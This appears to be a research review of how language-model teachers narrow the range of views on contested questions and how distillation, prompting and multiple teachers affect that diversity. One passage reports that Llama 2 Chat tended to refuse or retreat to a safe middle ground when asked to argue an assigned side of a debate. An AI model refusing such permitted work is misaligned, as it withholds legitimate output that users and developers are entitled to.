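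The two papers also differ on the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues saw two main clusters, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new answers from 15 models and found a river in 80.5 percent of them and a weaver in 13.6 percent, along with a long tail of rarer metaphors, much of which came from answers that offered several. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, 85.1 percent used the river, and the effective number of metaphors was only 1.86. A training set with fifty such answers would include about 43 rivers. Time is a favourable example for the original paper, however, because it was among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

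People have also compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that keeps making the comparison may be copying them. Neither paper has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect one but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, used an older collection of volunteers' answers as a human baseline. They took 390 prompts in 13 languages, each with about three human answers, and drew 50 answers per prompt from each of 23 models with downloadable weights. Two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.750 for answers from two different models and 0.657 for answers from two different people. The fairest comparison is between different models and different people, since no one person answered the same prompt repeatedly.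 For a developer using a single teacher, however, the same-model figure is the relevant one.

The models' answers were about four times as long as people's, which could have distorted the comparison. Davey and colleagues therefore cut every answer to 500 characters and measured overlap by counting shared four-character sequences instead of using embeddings. The overlap was 0.27 among answers from the same model and 0.13 among answers from different people, almost the same gap as without the cut. This supports the claim that models repeat themselves more than people repeat each other, though the comparison has only three human answers per prompt and doesn't show how many ideas are missing.

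### Opinions in surveys

Creative writing makes up 58 percent of the requests in the collection that Jiang and colleagues sampled from, and repetition in creative writing doesn't show that a model keeps taking the same side on a contested question such as school spending. Survey questions test that more directly, though only for the answers that the survey offers.

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically gave one answer option a probability above 0.99, even on questions that divide the public. Its answers were close to the most common views of liberals and moderates but left out the disagreement within each group. For example, it expressed more than 99 percent approval of Joe Biden. A hundred sampled answers from such a teacher would contain about one dissent, and a student would learn hardly anything more from its probabilities. Base models were closer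 to the public's distribution of answers, but so was a tuned model from AI21 Labs, which behaved much like them, so not every form of assistant training had this effect.

That model is long obsolete, but newer ones show the same pattern. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families with their post-trained versions. Post-training is all the training after pre-training that turns a base model into an assistant. The models answered 59 Pew questions about the economy in free text, as if in an interview, and another model sorted the answers into Pew's four options. The table gives the average distances from the human answers, with and without a demographic group named in the prompt.

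| Source of answers | Total variation | Wasserstein (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 0.25–0.27 | 0.42–0.46 |
| Post-trained models | 0.37–0.46 | 0.57–0.70 |
| All four options equally | 0.27 | 0.58 |

The base models did better on both measures, but on total variation they hardly beat an equal split. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) repeated survey experiments with language models and found that instruction-tuned models' answers varied less than people's. Base models' answers varied more, but many more of them were invalid, which makes base models awkward to use as teachers.

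When Grief-Albert and colleagues asked directly for the percentages of public opinion, the post-trained models were generally more accurate than their base versions, so their narrow answers did not come from a lack of this information. Claude Opus 4.6, which they tested only in this way, had a total variation distance of 0.14.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested the gap between describing a distribution and sampling from it, using 20 OpinionQA questions with five personas each. In 57 of the 100 combinations, the model gave the same answer all 50 times. The average entropy was 0.145 nats, or about 1.2 effective answers. A persona fits many people who would not all agree, so its answers should vary even if one person's might not. When the instructions in another test specified a distribution to draw from, the model still gave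 a single answer in more than 94 percent of calls. A developer who samples answers therefore gets much less variety than the teacher could report as percentages, which is one reason to try prompting as a remedy.

### Arguments and claims in longer answers

Survey options show positions but not the reasons behind them. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared both in *Argument Collapse*, using 195 *New York Times* debates in which several invited writers answered one question. The researchers gave the same questions to five models, from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Minimax families, without asking for varied answers. A language model then extracted each essay's main argument and judged which arguments substantially overlapped.

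Among the human writers, 65.3 percent of main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4 percent among the models. On whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for keeping essential hygiene but giving up the pursuit of total sterility. Two of the nine human writers argued something similar, while the others raised points such as the cultural relativity of hygiene and the religious meaning of purification.

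Kim and colleagues reduced each model's essays to one representative argument before comparing the models, so the 3.4 percent measures agreement between teachers. It suggests that switching teachers would add little, but it doesn't measure how much a single teacher varies. The human figure may be higher than it would be for a random group, since newspaper editors have reason to invite people who disagree.

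On questions with two clear sides, most of the models' essays took a side. 56.1 percent supported the proposition and 34.5 percent opposed it, compared with 49.7 and 43.1 percent of human essays. These totals cover many debates, so they would look fairly balanced even if a model always took the same side on any one question. The models took a strong stance less often than people did, in 63.4 percent of essays compared with 76.1 percent.

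Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, counted claims instead of arguments. They sent 27 models 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, and split the answers into 70 million claims. They then grouped claims that implied each other and calculated the effective number of distinct claims, adjusting for how completely each sample covered what a model would say.

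The number of effective claims per topic rose between late 2022 and 2025 in every model family except Qwen, so older models are not a safe guide to how narrow newer ones are. But even GPT-5, the model with the most, averaged 2,621, compared with 3,110 in the top 40 web pages from a Google search. Models answering without retrieved documents averaged about 940. Letting them read web pages first added about 660, which suggests that missing source material is part of the problem.

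However, a model can make many different claims while taking only one position. It could state hundreds of facts about nuclear weapons and use them all to argue for disarmament. The requests also differed in wording, so the answers had more reason to vary than fifty answers to one prompt. The essays are more direct evidence of how a model answers contested questions.

### Why post-training narrows answers

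Post-training often starts with supervised fine-tuning on example answers and continues with preference optimisation, which uses comparisons between answers. In a common version, annotators choose the better of two answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from its earlier probabilities. The ideal result of this training is

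π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is the earlier probability of answer y, r(y) is its reward, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the earlier probabilities.

With a small β, this training turns a modest preference into near certainty. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and 60 percent of annotators prefer the first. A standard reward model would score the first answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4055. If β is 0.1, training makes the first answer exp(4.055), or about 58, times as likely as the second. The model then gives the first answer 98 percent of the time, and the answer that 40 percent of annotators preferred only 2 percent of the time.

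The reward model can also score answers differently when people see no difference between them. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings per answer and found that reward model scores matched human ratings less closely when answers were of similar quality. Small, partly arbitrary differences in reward can therefore determine which of several equally liked answers the trained model favors, and a low β magnifies their effect.

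Annotators also have a taste for typical text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues that annotators tend to favour answers that a base model considers likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct. One can represent this by adding α log π₀(y) to the reward. The result then becomes

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1+α/β) exp(r(y)/β),

so the training raises the earlier probabilities to a power greater than 1, which makes common answers more common. If a base model started with the public's shares on the Pew education question and the power were 2, then 53.8, 34.0, 8.2 and 3.9 percent would become about 70, 28, 1.6 and 0.4 percent. This would happen even if annotators liked all four positions equally. More annotators would not fix it, because the preference is a shared bias and not noise.

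Kim and colleagues found a similar preference on contested questions. They used six automatic evaluators to compare essays from 102 debates, setting those whose main argument appeared in other essays against those whose main argument was unique. When people had written the essays, Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model trained on human preferences, favoured the shared arguments in 75 percent of debates. Shared arguments may be common partly because they are good. An evaluator designed to judge argument quality also favoured them, in 62 percent of debates. Replacing human annotators with a model would not necessarily help. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that model judges favour text that is easy for them to predict, whoever wrote it.

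Researchers disagree about which training stage narrows a model's answers most. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu which found that supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and direct preference optimisation reduced it. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites another study that found much of the loss occurred during supervised fine-tuning. In the experiments of *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, supervised fine-tuning could increase or decrease diversity, because some models started out less varied than the target data and others more, and training could bring both closer to it.

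The content of the example answers probably explains some of this disagreement. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced a model's habit of writing about lighthouses and men called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Distillation on written answers is supervised fine-tuning, so a developer who trains a model on thousands of even-handed essays with the same structure should expect it to develop a similar habit.

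Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest another possible cause. Post-training teaches the model to be one character, the helpful assistant, and when asked to speak as a Republican or a Protestant, it may produce the assistant's impression of one. In their survey experiment, post-trained models exaggerated differences between groups to about twice their real size, while base models shrank them to about 70 percent of it. They note that a general fall in entropy could explain the loss of diversity instead.

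Post-training may not be the only cause of narrow answers. Wright and colleagues found that larger models made less diverse claims than smaller ones, and suggest that larger models memorise more. Davey and colleagues found more repetition in languages that a model translates into well. Both results are correlations among finished models, so neither separates the effects of pre-training from those of post-training.

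### Are the missing views gone, or gathered into one answer?

Low variety between answers would matter less if each answer contained all the views. Lake and colleagues concluded that assistant training had roughly this effect on Llama 2, by filtering out poor material and combining the useful rest into one longer answer. Their evidence for the filtering comes from 50 open-ended questions, many of them requests for advice. They drew five answers to each question from the base model. GPT-4 then rated how helpful each answer was and, separately, how much of its content also appeared in the Chat model's answer.

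The test is weak on minority views. Base models often write badly, and a rare opinion gets a low helpfulness rating when the answer containing it rambles. GPT-4 is also post-trained, so it may share the preferences behind the filtering.

In the same study, GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to the controversial questions shared more vocabulary from one draw to the next than Llama 2 Chat's did (0.45 against 0.36), although they were shorter, averaging 98 words against 412. Greater length therefore cannot explain their similarity.

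Better answers may not have required losing so much variety, either. When Lake and colleagues put three example questions and answers in the base model's prompt, without further training, its average helpfulness on the controversial questions rose from 2.2 to 4.0, most of the way to the Chat model's 4.8. The word overlap between its answers rose only from 0.17 to 0.23, about a third of the way to the Chat model's.

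Later studies that compare models with people suggest that models leave out many of the views people hold. The chat models in OvertonBench covered only 39 percent of participants' viewpoints on average. Kim and colleagues compared the supporting reasons in essays that shared a main argument, in 16 of the *New York Times* debates. Of the human writers' reasons, 41.0 percent were unique, compared with 9.1 percent of the models'. When Kim and colleagues grouped similar reasons from people and models together, 85.5 percent of the human reasons fell into groups with no model reasons, so the models had apparently missed them.

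The human writers' reasons were also more specific. They often cited a particular case, such as the flood damage from Hurricane Sandy, or a concrete measure, such as bicycle lanes separated from traffic. The models more often relied on general principles and unnamed research. An essay that argues for one position need not include every view, so asking for one is a harsher test than asking for an overview. But a student model trained on such essays would learn a small set of general reasons, even if the training set had the right number of essays on each side.

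Neither of these studies included base models, so they show that finished assistants leave views out, but not whether post-training removed them. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared base models with finished assistants, but used survey questions that call for one position at a time. To settle the question Lake and colleagues raised, researchers would have to ask both versions of a current model the same contested questions and check the answers against views collected from people. Outside researchers can't do this for the strongest models because developers don't release the base versions.

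## Can prompting or extra teachers widen the range of views?

A developer who wants more variety than a teacher model gives by default can ask it for several answers at once, assign it a side, or tell it what kind of person to answer as. The developer can also add more teachers. Most of these methods increase variety on some measure, but a training set for contested questions also needs to contain views that people actually hold, in roughly the right proportions and stated in terms their holders would accept.

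### Asking for several answers at once

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ask the model for five answers instead of one, each with a numerical probability. The prompt tells the model to sample from the full distribution of answers or, to get rarer ones, only from answers with a probability below 0.10.

"Verbalized Sampling: How to Mitigate Mode Collapse and Unlock LLM Diversity" argues that a post-trained model tends to return the most likely response to a prompt. If the prompt asks for a joke about coffee, that response is one stock joke, but if it asks for a distribution of jokes, the most likely response contains several. When Claude 4 Sonnet was asked for a distribution of US states, the probabilities it gave were close to how often the states' names appear in a large collection of web text. When asked directly for a state, it mostly named one of a few, such as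 California or Texas.

For poems, stories and jokes, Verbalized Sampling raised embedding diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level of direct prompting, and larger models gained more. Human raters also saw more variety, but asking for probabilities was not always the reason. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), pairs of jokes scored 1.83 with direct prompting, 2.93 with a plain request for five jokes and 3.01 when the prompt also asked for probabilities. For stories, the scores were 2.74, 2.76 and 3.06, so almost all of the gain came from asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling had no general advantage over a plain request for all the answers. With up to 100 answers per question from GPT-4o, coverage on a set of simple questions was 92.8 percent for the plain request and 77.6 percent for the original Verbalized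 Sampling prompt.

Zhang and colleagues also tested Verbalized Sampling as a source of training data. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 competition maths questions, another model solved them, and three small models trained on the solutions. Their average accuracy was 32.8 percent before this training. It fell to 30.6 percent when the questions came from direct prompting and rose to 36.1 percent when they came from Verbalized Sampling. Varied data helped the small models, but the variety was in the questions, each of which had one solution, whereas a model learning about school spending needs several answers to the same question.

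Rewording the prompt is even easier. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. They measured the effective rank of a model's answers, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the answers' embeddings vary. The poet prompt raised it from 17.4 to 28.9, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a difference that could be due to chance. A developer who checked only the embeddings would probably have overestimated the gain.

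### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Sampling a teacher's answers is usually less accurate, and yields less variety, than asking it for percentages. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) compared three ways of getting a group's opinions from a model: reading its next-token probabilities, having it write a sequence of 30 answers in a form like "ABBBAAB", and having it state percentages. The questions came from OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and a new survey on interest in 235 books. The table shows each method's average total variation distance from the real answers of the group named in the prompt.

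| Method | GPT-4 | Claude Opus | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentages | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Sequence of 30 answers | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Next-token probabilities | 0.55 | not tested | 0.50 |

Giving every option the same probability would have scored 0.36, better than the next-token probabilities that soft distillation copies.

Meister and colleagues define the *knowledge-to-simulation gap* as

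(error of the sequence / error of the stated percentages) − 1.

It was 21 percent for GPT-4 and 44 percent for Claude Opus. Part of it comes from the sequence being short, because even 30 draws from the true distribution would differ from that distribution by 0.115 on average.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* found a wider gap between the two approaches on 100 OpinionQA questions with GPT-4o. Drawing one answer from each of 100 personas missed the Pew results by 0.46, while a single request for percentages missed them by 0.22. Verbalized Sampling did about as well as the request for percentages. Matching the personas to Pew's actual respondents did not help, and the sampled answers still missed by 0.48. Sampling did worse even on the 25 questions that the model described worst, where the sampled answers were off by 0.49 and the stated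 percentages by 0.34.

Raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random, does not solve the problem. A model divides its raw scores by the temperature T before turning them into probabilities, so if two options' scores differ by g, the odds between them are exp(g/T). A 70/30 split requires g/T to equal ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. When the prompt specified a distribution to draw from, the scores of GPT-4o's top two options sometimes differed by more than 14. Getting a 70/30 split would then require a temperature of about 17, but developers can't set it above 2.

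The difficulty also arises outside opinions. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B could recognise which biased coin had produced a set of flips but could not produce flips with the right bias. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) reports that powerful models sample poorly on their own but can turn random seeds supplied in the prompt into draws from a target distribution. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models described distributions better than they sampled from them, but Centaur-70B, a model specialised in human behaviour, ranked second when sampled and last when asked for percentages.

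For training data, ordinary software should make the random draw, as Meister and colleagues suggest for simulations. The developer asks the teacher for the percentages, uses software to draw a position for each training example at those odds, and then asks the teacher to write an answer from that position. If a teacher put the shares on the Pew education question at 50, 35, 10 and 5 percent, about 50 of 1,000 answers would oppose the spending, whereas sampling the same teacher directly 1,000 times might produce none.

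The estimate can still be badly wrong for small groups. An error of 0.22 means that 22 of every 100 training examples express the wrong position. Only 12 percent of the public chose either "lower priority" or "should not be done", so a teacher with a typical error could leave out both views. Survey shares are a better source where they exist, and nobody can check the teacher's estimate without them.

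For applications that need a separate answer from each persona, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* proposes varying the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt. This reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.36 without extra compute. It also made real differences between groups more visible, with the gaps between Democratic and Republican personas following Pew's more closely. In open-ended survey tasks, where there are no options to reorder, paraphrasing the question raised entropy by 0.98 nats on average, which multiplies the effective number of answers by about 2.7.

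### Having two copies argue opposite sides

Once the developer has drawn the positions, the teacher has to argue for each of them, and a model trained to be a careful assistant may not be willing to. In *Can LLMs Speak For Diverse People?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to address this with DEBATunE, which they built around 710 debate topics, such as whether organ donation should be mandatory.

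Li and colleagues had two copies of ChatGPT debate each other. The first wrote a statement supporting a given argument, the second attacked it, and the first replied and revised its case. After two rounds, the first copy wrote a final statement based on the whole exchange. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama model on statements for both sides of 630 topics and tested it on the other 80. GPT-4 estimated how much of each answer supported or opposed the proposition, without being given the assigned side. An answer passed if it kept strictly to that side.

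The student passed 96.9 percent of the time, compared with 87.9 percent for a student trained on ChatGPT's statements without debate. Nearly all the improvement was in answers opposing the proposition, where the pass rate rose from 81.3 to 97.9 percent. For answers supporting it, the rate rose only from 94.6 to 95.8 percent. The debate seems to have helped mainly where the student would otherwise have tended to agree with the proposition.

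Llama 2 Chat, at the same size and without this training, passed only 31.3 percent of the time. According to Li and colleagues, it tended to refuse or look for a safe middle ground. A teacher can therefore omit a view because of its training as an assistant, even if it could write the argument.

DEBATunE actually distills a model on contested questions, which is rare in this literature, but its test is narrow. Each topic has only two sides, another ChatGPT model wrote the arguments in the prompts, and the score measures only whether an answer stays on its side. Alpaca, an older model, scored 91.0 percent largely by repeating the argument in the prompt. Nobody asked people who hold these views, such as opponents of mandatory organ donation, whether the student's answers expressed their reasons.

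### Answering as a member of a group

Developers also commonly use persona prompting, which asks the teacher to answer as a particular kind of person. A prompt that names only the group tends to produce one typical member, so *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generates several perspectives for each group.

The method starts with a survey question and a country. A model chooses which of education, religion and ethnicity are relevant, and the system combines these with age and gender to form groups, using public statistics. For each group, the model writes a persona and then several different perspectives that such a person might have. A model then assigns probabilities to the survey's answer options for each perspective, and the system averages them within groups and then across groups.

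In a test with Qwen2.5-7B on countries with detailed survey data, the average Jensen-Shannon distance from the country's answers fell from 0.31 with one perspective per group to 0.21 with several. The distance for individual groups also fell, from 0.38 to 0.27, so the improvement did not come only from errors that cancelled out in the national average.

But more varied perspectives were not necessarily more accurate. When Wu and colleagues replaced the small model that wrote the perspectives with a larger one, the perspectives became more diverse, but the distance rose from 0.268 to 0.279 on the full set of questions and from 0.255 to 0.310 on health and environment questions. Weighting all groups equally also worked slightly better than weighting them by estimated population, partly because the larger groups had larger errors. If the group estimates and population weights were both accurate,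 weighting by population should have worked better.

These scores concern survey options, not whether the written perspectives sound like the people they describe. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested that in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*. They recruited 3,200 participants across 16 demographic identities in the United States and asked open questions, such as what it is like to be a woman in American society or what people think about immigration. Members of each group answered for themselves, and outsiders wrote answers imitating them. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, also answered 100 times for each identity. The researchers then used six measures to compare the models' answers with both sets of human answers.

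On the question about living with an identity, the models' answers for White people were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons, compared with 18 of 24 for people with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for non-binary people. On political questions, the count was 32 of 48 for non-binary people and 15 of 48 for White people. When GPT-4 gave a view on immigration as someone with impaired vision, it focused on being unable to see the crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues suggest this happens because web text rarely identifies its author's demographic group, so text that names a group is often written about its members rather than by them. The comparisons measure which human texts the models' answers resembled more, not whether readers from the group would have accepted those answers.

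The models' answers also varied less than those of the group's actual members on nearly every measure. When Wang and colleagues sorted the answers into five categories, a set of 100 from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three. Raising GPT-4's temperature to 1.4 made its answers incoherent, and they still varied less in meaning than people's.

A demographic label can also exaggerate differences. Meister and colleagues found that simulated Democrats were much keener readers than real ones. Across the books in their survey, the models gave "very unlikely to read" an average probability of 13 percent, compared with 33 percent among real Democrats. They gave "very likely" 25 percent, compared with 12 percent among real Democrats.

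Some changes to the prompt reduce these problems. Wang and colleagues found that using names associated with Black men and women often produced answers closer to those of group members than using an explicit label did, though names worked less well for White people. Demographic labels may be unnecessary if the goal is only a wide range of answers, because random personas, with details such as pets and favourite meals, produced the widest range on three of the four models.

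### Adding more teachers

In *Modular Pluralism*, one main model works with six smaller "community" models. All six start from the same version of Mistral 7B, and each receives further training on either news or social media text with a left-wing, centrist or right-wing slant. How the system combines them depends on the kind of pluralism it aims for:

- For a multi-view answer, each community model writes a comment and the main model summarises the comments.
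- For a named viewpoint, the main model picks the comment that fits it best and bases its answer on that.
- To match a population, the main model produces one set of answer probabilities after reading each comment, and the system averages them with a weight for each community.

In the first case, five human judges generally found the combined answers more pluralistic than those from a model told to reflect diverse values and perspectives. That simple instruction often produced rigid "on the one hand, on the other" text.

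However, the main model's summaries reflected only 51.2 percent of the community models' comments on average, according to an entailment model. The figure was 57.7 percent for comments from models trained on social media and 44.7 percent for those from models trained on news. About a third of the sentences in the summaries contained material from none of the comments. A student trained on these summaries would therefore learn partly from the main model's choices about what to keep and add. Keeping the comments as separate training examples could avoid this loss, but each answer would then present only one view.

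Adding models trained on cultural texts from different continents improved coverage of the listed values. With ChatGPT as the main model, coverage rose from 29 percent with the original six community models to 38 percent with the larger mixture. With Llama 2 13B, it rose from 15 to 25 percent. But the larger mixture was worse at predicting the answers of American groups, so adding models can also make a system represent its intended population less well.

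Improving the prompt can help more than adding models. Wu and colleagues' method used one copy of Mistral 7B to write all its perspectives, yet on GlobalOpinionQA it had a lower average error than Modular Pluralism with all four models they tested. Later work also trained a single model to give multi-view answers that score higher than Modular Pluralism's.

Multi-teacher distillation trains one student on the output of several teachers. The developer can pool their written answers or average their probabilities:

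P(v) = Σ wᵢ Pᵢ(v),

where Pᵢ(v) is teacher i's probability for answer v, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. Suppose two teachers with equal weight answer the Pew question, and each always gives the same answer. If both choose "top priority", their average is 0.46 from the public in total variation, the same as for one of them alone. If one chooses "top priority" and the other "important", the average is only 0.16 away, even though neither teacher varies its own answers. The benefit comes entirely from their disagreement.

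Current assistants often disagree less than their number suggests. They learn from much of the same web text, and their developers reward similar qualities in post-training. Some also train on text from other models. If several teachers estimate public opinion and their errors have the same size and a correlation of ρ, averaging n of them is as useful as averaging

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent teachers. With a correlation of 0.6, chosen here only for illustration, five teachers are worth about 1.5 independent ones, and no number of teachers is worth more than 1.7.

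Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar pattern in models' metaphors. One model's 50 answers to a prompt had an average effective rank of 17.4, while 750 answers from 15 models had 43.7. Fifteen times as many answers gave only about 2.5 times the variety on this measure, and some of that increase may reflect the larger sample. The measure covers wording and imagery, not political positions, but the close similarity between different models' answers and arguments also suggests that extra teachers add limited variety.

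Pooling works better when teachers have different quirks. When *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* asked for a random number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o chose 42 in 78 percent of cases, while models from five other families favoured 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1. Combining these six models would give at least five different numbers. But pooling would not remove a shared preference for moderate, even-handed answers on school spending. A second teacher trained on unusual sources may therefore add more than several extra general-purpose assistants. People can also add views that the models all lack. *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation* (2026) cites research by Abels and colleagues suggesting that crowds of language models alone may worsen bias, while mixed crowds of people and models reduce it.

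### How far can one teacher stand in for many people?

The answer depends on whether the teacher has information about a view, will state it when asked, and states it accurately. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

Teachers have a fair amount of information about how common different views are. Meister and colleagues asked crowd workers to estimate the same distributions for the OpinionQA and book questions. The workers' estimates were off by 0.25 on average, while GPT-4's stated percentages were off by 0.20. Outperforming the workers is an easy test, since people are known to misjudge what supporters of the other party think, but the result suggests that one strong teacher can at least supply a first estimate. Its information about why people hold a view is harder to check against surveys.

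Willingness is the easiest of the three to change. DEBATunE made a small model argue almost any assigned side, and a clear prompt can often get the same result from a capable teacher. Refusals and hedged answers are also easy to detect in a training set, so a developer can remove them or prompt the teacher again.

Accuracy is the main obstacle, because an invented or stereotyped reason can look plausible to someone who does not hold the view. When Meister and colleagues gave the models a group's actual answers to five similar questions, the estimates improved for every model except GPT-3.5, and the simulated Democrats' reading habits became more realistic. One teacher can therefore write most of the text for a varied training set, but people still need to provide the share of people who hold each view and some of the reasons. Members of the groups should also check whether the answers represent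 them.

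## How much of the teacher's spread of views reaches the student?

A student can end up with fewer views than its teacher. The developer may sample too few of the teacher's answers to capture a rare view, or the student may fail to reproduce a view that was in its training data. Simple arithmetic gives the size of the sampling problem. The training problem is harder to assess because the published experiments seem to conflict, with students narrower than their teachers in some and broader in others.

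### Drawing enough answers

Suppose a teacher matches the public on the Pew education question, so it answers "should not be done" 3.9 percent of the time. The chance that n independent draws include that answer at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.039)ⁿ.

If a view appears in 3.9 percent of the teacher's answers, five draws have an 18 percent chance of including it at least once, and it takes 76 draws to reach 95 percent. With a budget of 10,000 answers, a developer could ask 10,000 questions once each or 131 questions 76 times each.

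Small samples also distort a view's share. With five draws, an answer whose true share is 3.9 percent is either missing or makes up at least a fifth of the examples for that question. Even with 76 draws, its share would typically be off by about 2 percentage points, more than half the true value.

Soft distillation avoids this problem on multiple-choice questions, because the teacher's probabilities always include the 3.9 percent. For essays, the student still needs at least one complete text from the opposing side.

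### Training on one answer per question

Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, tested what students learn from a single sampled answer. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on expert-written biomedical questions and answers, then used it to teach ten students based on the even smaller DistilGPT2, all starting from the same weights. They drew 1,000 responses from each model and reduced the responses' embeddings to a single dimension. The students' responses spread over a noticeably narrower range than the teacher's. They argue that a single draw from a distribution with several peaks teaches the student only one of those peaks.

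They support this with a theorem. Imagine that a teacher says yes half the time and no half the time, and that a developer trains many students, each on one draw. Half the students will always say yes and half will always say no. Averaged over all the students, the answers are still split evenly, but no individual student varies at all. In general, if p_T is the teacher's distribution, p_S a student's, and E the average over students, then

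H(E[p_S]) ≤ H(p_T) implies E[H(p_S)] ≤ H(p_T).

This holds because the entropy of an average is never lower than the average of the entropies. But the result depends heavily on the condition on the left, which can fail when students give probability to answers that the teacher never gives, since that widens the average. Cui and Pei checked the condition at six teacher temperatures, and it held for at least 99.96 percent of prompts. But they used the variance of embeddings in place of entropy, and opposing answers can have similar embeddings, so the check is weaker for positions than for general content.

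Training on more responses per question modestly improved how well the students' variation matched the teacher's. Cui and Pei measured how much ten answers to the same question differed from one another, for both the teacher and the students, then calculated how well the teacher's variation on a question predicted the students'. The teacher's variation explained 7.1 percent of the differences in student variation between questions when training used one response per question, 10.9 percent with three, and 13.8 percent with five. The students' average variation hardly changed (a cosine distance of 0.678 with one response and 0.657 with five), so the extra responses mainly affected which questions the students varied on.

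That is the right thing to improve for contested questions, because a student should vary its answers on school spending if the teacher does, and give one answer on the boiling point of water. At 13.8 percent, these students had learned little about which questions drew varied answers from their teacher.

Cui and Pei also recommend averaging the teacher's responses, for reasons that don't carry over to contested questions. In linear regression, where the teacher's output is a true value plus random noise, the average of k outputs has 1/k the variance of a single output and is the best available estimate of the true value. Language model students trained on an average of five responses also came slightly closer to the reference answers than students trained on the five texts separately (an average similarity of 0.365 against 0.353).

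On a contested question, the student is supposed to learn the variation that averaging removes. With the Pew options numbered from 1 to 4, a single answer has a variance of 0.64, and an average of five answers has a variance of 0.13. These averages cluster around 1.62, a position between "top priority" and "important" that no respondent could choose. Using the most common of several samples as the target also removes the variation. Training on all the sampled texts separately keeps the positions distinct.

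### Forward and reverse KL

Even with plenty of samples, a student that cannot copy its teacher exactly has to make errors, and the training objective influences which ones. Developers mostly choose between the two directions of the KL divergence. If P is the teacher's distribution and Q the student's, they are

forward KL = Σ P(v) log [P(v)/Q(v)]

reverse KL = Σ Q(v) log [Q(v)/P(v)].

Forward KL weights each mismatch by how often the teacher gives the answer, so it becomes very large when the student almost never gives an answer the teacher gives often. Reverse KL weights each mismatch by how often the student gives the answer. It becomes large when the student often gives an answer the teacher rarely gives, but an answer the student never gives adds nothing to it.

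For example, suppose a polarised teacher calls education spending a "top priority" 48 percent of the time, says it "should not be done" 48 percent of the time, and gives each of the two middle answers 2 percent of the time. Suppose also that the student is too small to learn this pattern and can either give only answers at one end of the scale or spread its answers evenly across all four options. Real students have more options, but they use one set of weights for every question and cannot fit all the questions perfectly.

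| Student's answers | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Effective answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Top priority" 94 percent, the others 2 percent each | 1.20 | 0.57 | 1.3 |
| All four 25 percent each | 0.53 | 0.94 | 4.0 |

Training lowers whichever divergence the developer chooses, so forward KL leads to the even student and reverse KL to the one-sided student. The one-sided student has a high forward KL because it rarely answers "should not be done", and that answer alone adds 0.48 × ln(0.48/0.02), or 1.53, to the sum. The even student has a high reverse KL because it chooses middle options half the time, while the teacher hardly ever does.

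The teacher has 2.4 effective answers. Both students match it poorly, each at a total variation distance of 0.46. The student trained with forward KL keeps both of the teacher's main views but mixes them with an equal number of answers the teacher rarely gives. A developer who looked only at entropy would think this student had a wider range of views than its teacher.

Forward and reverse KL both give a student little incentive to preserve a rare view, though forward KL penalizes its near-disappearance more. Suppose the teacher gives one of two answers 3.9 percent of the time. If the student gives it 2 percent of the time, forward KL is only 0.007 nats and reverse KL is 0.006. If the student gives it 0.1 percent of the time, forward KL is 0.106 nats, about three times the reverse KL of 0.035. Under either objective, a student can lose half of a small minority view's share with hardly any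 effect on the training loss.

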